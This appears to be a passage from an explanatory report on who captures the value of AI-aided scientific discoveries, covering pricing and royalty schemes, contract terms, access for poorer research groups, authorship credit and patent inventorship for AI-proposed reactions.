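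Some firms do more than one of these jobs. Google trains models and uses AlphaEvolve in its own data centres. In October 2026 OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose software coordinates the teams and outside partners that develop a drug. OpenAI is combining it with Rosalind, its own models and tools for the life sciences.

When the drug maker GSK tested Chai Discovery, a startup whose models design proteins, GSK chose the targets, Chai's model supplied the designs, and GSK made and tested them in its own laboratory. According to *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, GSK signed a contract only after it found designs that worked for every target. Christopher Austin, who oversees research technology at GSK, hadn't believed Chai's earlier paper when he read it.

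### Four arrangements

| | Researcher pays for a public model | Researcher gets free access | Joint project | Company works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The fifty-problem physics test | Andreas Karch's own research | The TEMPO reaction | The Navier–Stokes proof |
| Question | Physicists | Karch | Scientists set the goal, and GPT-5.4 narrowed it | Fefferman, for the Clay Institute |
| Model | Five commercial models | A public OpenAI model | GPT-5.4 and Maria | An unreleased OpenAI model |
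| Computing | The organisers | OpenAI | The two companies | OpenAI |
| Laboratory | None | None | Molecule.one | None |
| Checking | The organisers and the specialists | Karch | Chemists, by hand | A computer, through a formal proof |
| Control of publication | The organisers | Karch | The two companies | OpenAI |

A researcher who pays for a public model keeps the most control. Chandra and colleagues estimated that the computing for all 500 attempts at their problems cost about $1,170. They decided what to publish, and they reported that Google's model solved 34 problems and OpenAI's solved 49, although one of the two coordinators works at Google DeepMind.

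Karch has similar control but doesn't pay for it. Kagan-Kans reports that OpenAI gives him a high-tier ChatGPT subscription because it likes to see physicists using its models. The company gets publicity and a demanding user, and Karch gets an agent that runs almost around the clock. His favourable opinion of GPT-6 Astra is probably sincere, but readers should know that his subscription is free. He might have to change how he works if OpenAI withdrew it.

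In the TEMPO project, OpenAI had a leading model but needed a chemistry laboratory, which Molecule.one provided. Molecule.one's chemists chose which proposals to test and controlled the equipment, so they could refuse to make a hazardous compound even if the model proposed it. OpenAI describes their role as an extra safeguard against dangerous experiments.

When an AI company works alone, outsiders see only what it decides to announce. They can check the Navier–Stokes proof, but they can't work out how often the unreleased model fails.

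### Who gains when the model is cheap

Suppose a calculation would take a physicist a day and cost $400 in salary. GPT-6 Astra does it for $2.33, and the physicist spends an hour checking the answer, which costs $50 in salary. The research group saves about $348, and OpenAI receives $2.33. OpenAI can't charge close to $348 while Anthropic and Google sell models that do much the same job.

The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain, shows how competition changes the split. Each contributor's share is the amount the project gains when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. If a discovery needs a chemist's question, a laboratory and an AI model, and only one model is suitable, the project gains nothing until the last of the three joins. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the gain.

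Now suppose there are two equally good models, and the project needs only one. A model gets credit only if it joins after the chemist and the laboratory but before the other model. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so each model's share is 1/12. The chemist and the laboratory get 5/12 each. In a real negotiation the models' share could fall further, because each company would rather undercut the other than lose the customer.

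Cheap general models therefore give an advantage to whoever has something scarcer, such as a laboratory, private data or a good question. Molecule.one has worked with both OpenAI and Google, so neither can easily dictate terms to it. Molecule.one has even less reason to give up a large share if its model for predicting reactions is as good as it advertises.

Model companies can do well by selling cheaply to many people. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives figures that work out to about $10 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt of computing in each year from 2023 to 2025. She believes more computing would have brought in more customers sooner. If so, a company that uses its computers for its own research gives up sales.

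### Why a company might do the research itself

OpenAI gave up few sales to produce the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof cost several million dollars in computing, less than a thousandth of the company's annual revenue at the end of 2025, and newspapers around the world covered the result. A company needs only a short head start for such projects, since at 88 hours each it could attempt eight in a row in a month before releasing its model.

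A company earns money directly from a discovery only if it can stop others from using it freely. Nobody can patent a theorem, so in mathematics the reward is mostly reputation. But a company can patent a new catalyst. Suppose the catalyst would save each of five manufacturers $10 million a year. If all five can buy the model that finds it, they compete and pass much of the saving on to their customers. If the model's owner keeps the model to itself, finds the catalyst first and patents it, the owner could charge each manufacturer $6 million a year and collect $30 million of the $50 million saved.

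That plan also needs a laboratory and people who know which catalysts matter. In the cases from 2023 to 2026, the results that model companies produced alone were mostly in mathematics, where they needed neither. A rival with a similar model could also find a way around the patent.

The companies have a reasonable case for this work. Solutions to famous problems are hard to fake, so these problems are a good test of what a model can do. OpenAI also paid for a search that no mathematics department could have afforded, and published a proof that anyone may use and check by computer.

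Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that the push to solve famous problems as a benchmark for AI harms their field. They accept that AI can solve such problems, but say the real goal is understanding.

The Yang–Mills proof supports part of their complaint. OpenAI decided when to produce it, but five outside theorists had to check what it proved and point out missing credit. Mathematicians also wrote the simpler Navier–Stokes proof that others are more likely to learn from. Publishing a correct answer is useful, but it leaves other people with work they didn't choose and may not be paid for. A company could reduce that work by hiring specialists to write an explanation and trace the earlier ideas before it announces a result.

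### Asking for a share of discoveries

Friar raised the idea of charging for discoveries in a post on 18 January 2026. She wrote that as AI moves into science and drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created" (IP is intellectual property, such as patents). Efrati presented this as a plan in *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries*, and some people thought it would apply to individual scientists.

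Kevin Weil of OpenAI then said that Friar had meant possible agreements with large organisations. He said the company wasn't doing this yet and that any such deal would not be "something that would impact individual users", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. On 3 February Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI might, for example, pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" in return. OpenAI had no such partnerships then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

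Whether a customer should accept depends on how much risk it can bear. Suppose a search for a catalyst uses $100,000 of computing and has a 5% chance of finding one worth $10 million. The AI company could charge $120,000 for the search, or pay for the computing itself and take 30% of any discovery. Leaving out laboratory costs, the results are:

| | Customer pays $120,000 | AI company takes 30% |
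|---|---|---|
| Customer's result if the search fails | −$120,000 | $0 |
| Customer's result if it succeeds | $9.88 million | $7 million |
| Customer's average result | $380,000 | $350,000 |
| AI company's average profit | $20,000 | $50,000 |

A small laboratory might take the second offer, because 19 out of 20 searches fail and it can't afford to lose $120,000 on each. A large drug maker that runs hundreds of searches would keep more by paying the ordinary price. The AI company also needs to run many searches, since it loses $100,000 on each failure.

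Chai sells only its models and has no drugs of its own. It is betting against the drug industry's long-held assumption that selling software to drug companies brings in little and that the real money comes from owning part of a drug. Chai signed six drug companies in nine months, and investors valued it at $3.8 billion in July 2026. 华尔街见闻 reports that it has about 40 employees. The valuation is only a forecast, but the six contracts show that drug companies will pay for a good enough model. OpenAI owns part of Chai, so it can profit from those sales without asking anyone for a royalty.

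Outcome-based pricing, in which a customer pays only when the AI succeeds, is further along than royalties. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* (2026) describes a report that OpenAI offers this to a few large customers. A customer might pay, for example, when the AI handles a support request from start to finish. OpenAI hasn't announced the arrangement, and the prices are unknown.

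Research is harder to price this way because people can disagree about what counts as success. If the A-Lab had paid an AI company $1,000 for each new material, it would have owed $41,000 by the first published count, $36,000 by the corrected count, and $3,000 or nothing by the critics' stricter standards. A formal proof is much easier to price, at least once people agree that it proves the right statement.

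The fee must also cover failures. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time breaks even by charging about 2% more than the cost of one attempt. If it succeeds on only 27% of whole research projects, it must charge 3.7 times the cost of an attempt to break even.

By July Friar was urging companies to judge AI by the value of completed work compared with its cost. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) points out that this suits OpenAI, whose models are among the most expensive. But the physics results give her argument some support. DeepSeek's model cost 75 cents per problem, compared with $2.33 for Astra, but it solved only 27 of the 50. If an expert paid $50 an hour spends an hour checking each answer, a correct answer costs about $94 with DeepSeek's model and $53 with Astra. The most expensive model isn't always the best value, since Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice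 as much as Astra and solved slightly fewer problems.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest a wider market in which researchers and AI agents negotiate payment for each contribution to a discovery. Their employer would sell many of those contributions. They warn that the market would need deliberate design, because private buyers tend to underpay for research that benefits everyone.

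### What the contracts give the customer

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for organisations, gave customers ownership of all output and transferred to them any rights OpenAI might have in it, rather than claiming a royalty. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, records the same clause in OpenAI's later business terms. OpenAI updated its separate *Service terms* (2026) on 13 November without adding any claim to discoveries. OpenAI's *Education terms* give similar rights to universities, and Anthropic's consumer terms give them to individuals.

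These terms don't contradict what Friar and Altman said, because a special agreement with a drug company could replace them. But under these terms, a chemist on an ordinary plan owes OpenAI only the price of the plan.

Owning an output gives a customer limited protection. The companies transfer their rights "if any", and sometimes there are none to transfer. According to Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?*, a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work made purely by AI has no copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. A customer who owns such a text may therefore be unable to stop others from copying it. Other customers can also get, and own, similar answers to similar questions, so two chemists could receive the same proposal.

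The contracts also limit what the AI company may do with a customer's material. OpenAI promises organisations that it won't use their prompts or outputs to improve its services unless they agree, and ConductAtlas records a similar promise in Anthropic's commercial terms. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, writes that the Navier–Stokes announcement was followed by a dispute over OpenAI's use of data. Whatever the facts of that dispute, researchers have good reason to check which terms cover their account before they type in an unpublished idea.

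The customer bears almost all responsibility for mistakes. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer must judge whether an output is accurate and suitable, and OpenAI's total liability is normally limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If an engineering firm pays $2,400 a year and a faulty calculation causes $5 million of damage, the firm could usually recover at most $2,400 from OpenAI. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence and a few other cases.

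OpenAI promises to defend business customers if someone claims that an output infringes a patent or copyright. But under its *Service terms*, that promise no longer applies if the customer modifies the output or combines it with products from elsewhere. A chemist who tests a proposed reaction with another company's reagents may therefore lose this protection.

### Who can afford the harder problems

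Theoretical physics has traditionally been cheap, which helped people at less wealthy institutions compete. Chandra and colleagues worry that this will change as researchers move on to harder problems. The prices of three results suggest how fast the cost can rise:

| Result | Computing cost | Number a group could afford with $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A typical problem from the fifty-problem test, with Astra | $2.33 | About 8,600 |
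| The nine-loop calculation, by one route | $1,000–2,000 | 10–20 |
| The Navier–Stokes proof | Several million dollars | None |

Cheap calculations make physics more equal. A theorist far from any expert on black strings can now use AI to calculate the Page time of one for less than the price of a coffee in Paris, as Suvrat Raju put it. When calculations are expensive, only groups with enough computers may be able to work on the best questions. A given calculation usually gets cheaper over time, so poorer groups may be able to do the same work a few years later, but by then somebody else will have published it.

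Free access helps only the people a company chooses. University laboratories in the United States can each apply for up to 30 free Rosalind accounts, for up to a year, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026). Raju works in Bengaluru, so a physics scheme with the same location rule would exclude him.

Open-weight models are a more dependable alternative, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that define the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, keep their data private and repeat an old result with the same version. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, the two open-weight models in the physics test, solved only about half of the problems, but Chandra and colleagues think hints from an expert would raise even the weakest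 agents' scores substantially. Poorer groups may also lack experts with time to give those hints.

OpenAI's contract also bars customers, with limited exceptions, from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. A university that wanted to train a free physics model on Astra's solutions would need to check whether OpenAI would count that model as a competitor.

Governments can also pay for access. President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the US Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

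The order told the department to set rules for owning, licensing and selling inventions made under the programme, including those from AI-directed experiments. Existing US law on cooperative research agreements suggests what companies can expect. If a national laboratory's staff invent something during such a project, the company can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed use. The government keeps the right to use the invention without paying, and the partners can keep some of the data private for up to five years. These terms encourage companies to contribute models and engineers, but they can give one company commercial control of a discovery that taxpayers helped fund. Public access to the computers would do more for equity if it came with a requirement to publish the results.

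### Whose name goes on the paper

A scientist's career depends on credit for papers, and journals need to know who is responsible for each one. AI has separated credit from responsibility, because a model can do most of the work on a paper but can't take responsibility for it.

Institutions differ on whether to credit AI as an author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The C-parameter paper lists only Schwartz because arXiv prohibits AI authors.

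If Claude found a paper's central argument, naming it as an author is more honest than listing only people, which misrepresents who did what and might win someone a job for work they couldn't have done. But authors also have duties after publication. The A-Lab's team, for example, had to reanalyse its data and publish a correction. Nobody could hold Claude to that duty, and Anthropic may have retired the model by the time a critic writes in.

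A company can correct a paper and can be sued. But if "OpenAI" is the only author, readers can't see which employees chose the problem or checked the result. The byline also credits the company with the whole achievement, including the part that came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. Listing contributions in detail would help more than changing the byline.

Chandra and colleagues offer a practical model by stating who supplied the problems, who ran the tests and who is accountable for the text. They also disclose that AI agents wrote code, analysed results and helped prepare the paper. Parisi and Zamponi went further by publishing their whole conversation with Claude. Readers of both papers can credit the AI for its work without treating it as a colleague who can be held responsible.

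### Could anyone patent the TEMPO reaction?

Patent law is stricter than academic custom, because a patent that names the wrong inventors can be invalid. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor. In guidance from November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person conceived the invention. To conceive it, a person must form a definite idea of the complete, working invention, and wanting a result such as a better reaction isn't enough.

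Testing someone else's idea usually doesn't make a scientist a co-inventor. In a 1994 case about the HIV drug AZT, an appeals court found that Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had conceived the inventions in five of its six patents before government scientists tested the drug, so the government scientists weren't co-inventors of those five.

If Molecule.one applied for a patent on using TEMPO to join primary sulfonamides to boronic acids, a competitor's lawyer could argue that no person conceived the invention. The lawyer could cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.4 "independently identified" the sulfonamides and suggested the oxidants. Jastrzębski of Molecule.one also writes that chemists hadn't considered TEMPO as a systematic way to raise the yield. Molecule.one's chemists had, however, set the broad goal and picked the proposal from a short list.

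The chemists could reply that they completed the invention when they recognised TEMPO's effect and confirmed it by hand. Courts accept that in an unpredictable field, an inventor may not have a complete idea until an experiment works. GPT-5.4 expressed doubt that TEMPO would help, so its proposal was arguably a guess. But it also analysed the first round of results and proposed the second round, which weakens the chemists' argument.

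| Possible patent claim | Who supplied the idea | Likely strength on inventorship |
|---|---|---|
| Using TEMPO with primary sulfonamides | GPT-5.4, towards a goal that people set | Weak |
| Using the cheaper 4-hydroxy-TEMPO | GPT-5.4, after the first round | Weak |
| The one-pot process from the Gemini project | AI systems proposed the reaction, and chemists found why it failed | Stronger, especially if a chemist chose the replacement ingredient |
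| An imaginary refinement, such as a chemist's plan to add TEMPO in stages | The chemist | Strong |

No court has ruled on these claims, and the first could also fail because Patrick Lam had already tried TEMPO in similar reactions. US inventors can apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, so the deadline for this reaction is June 2027, but most other countries expect them to apply before publishing.

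The patent office normally accepts the inventors an applicant names, so it might grant a patent with a weak inventorship claim that fails in court years later, after a company has built a factory around it. An industrial user that wants a reliable patent should record what each person decided, and when. The model company has an incentive to play down those contributions, because "the AI did it almost alone" is good advertising. Partners in a joint project need to settle this conflict before they write the announcement.

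The rule also limits what a model company could earn from a share of discoveries. If no person conceived the reaction, there may be no patent to license. A contract could still require the partner to pay a percentage of its sales, but a competitor could use the published recipe without paying.
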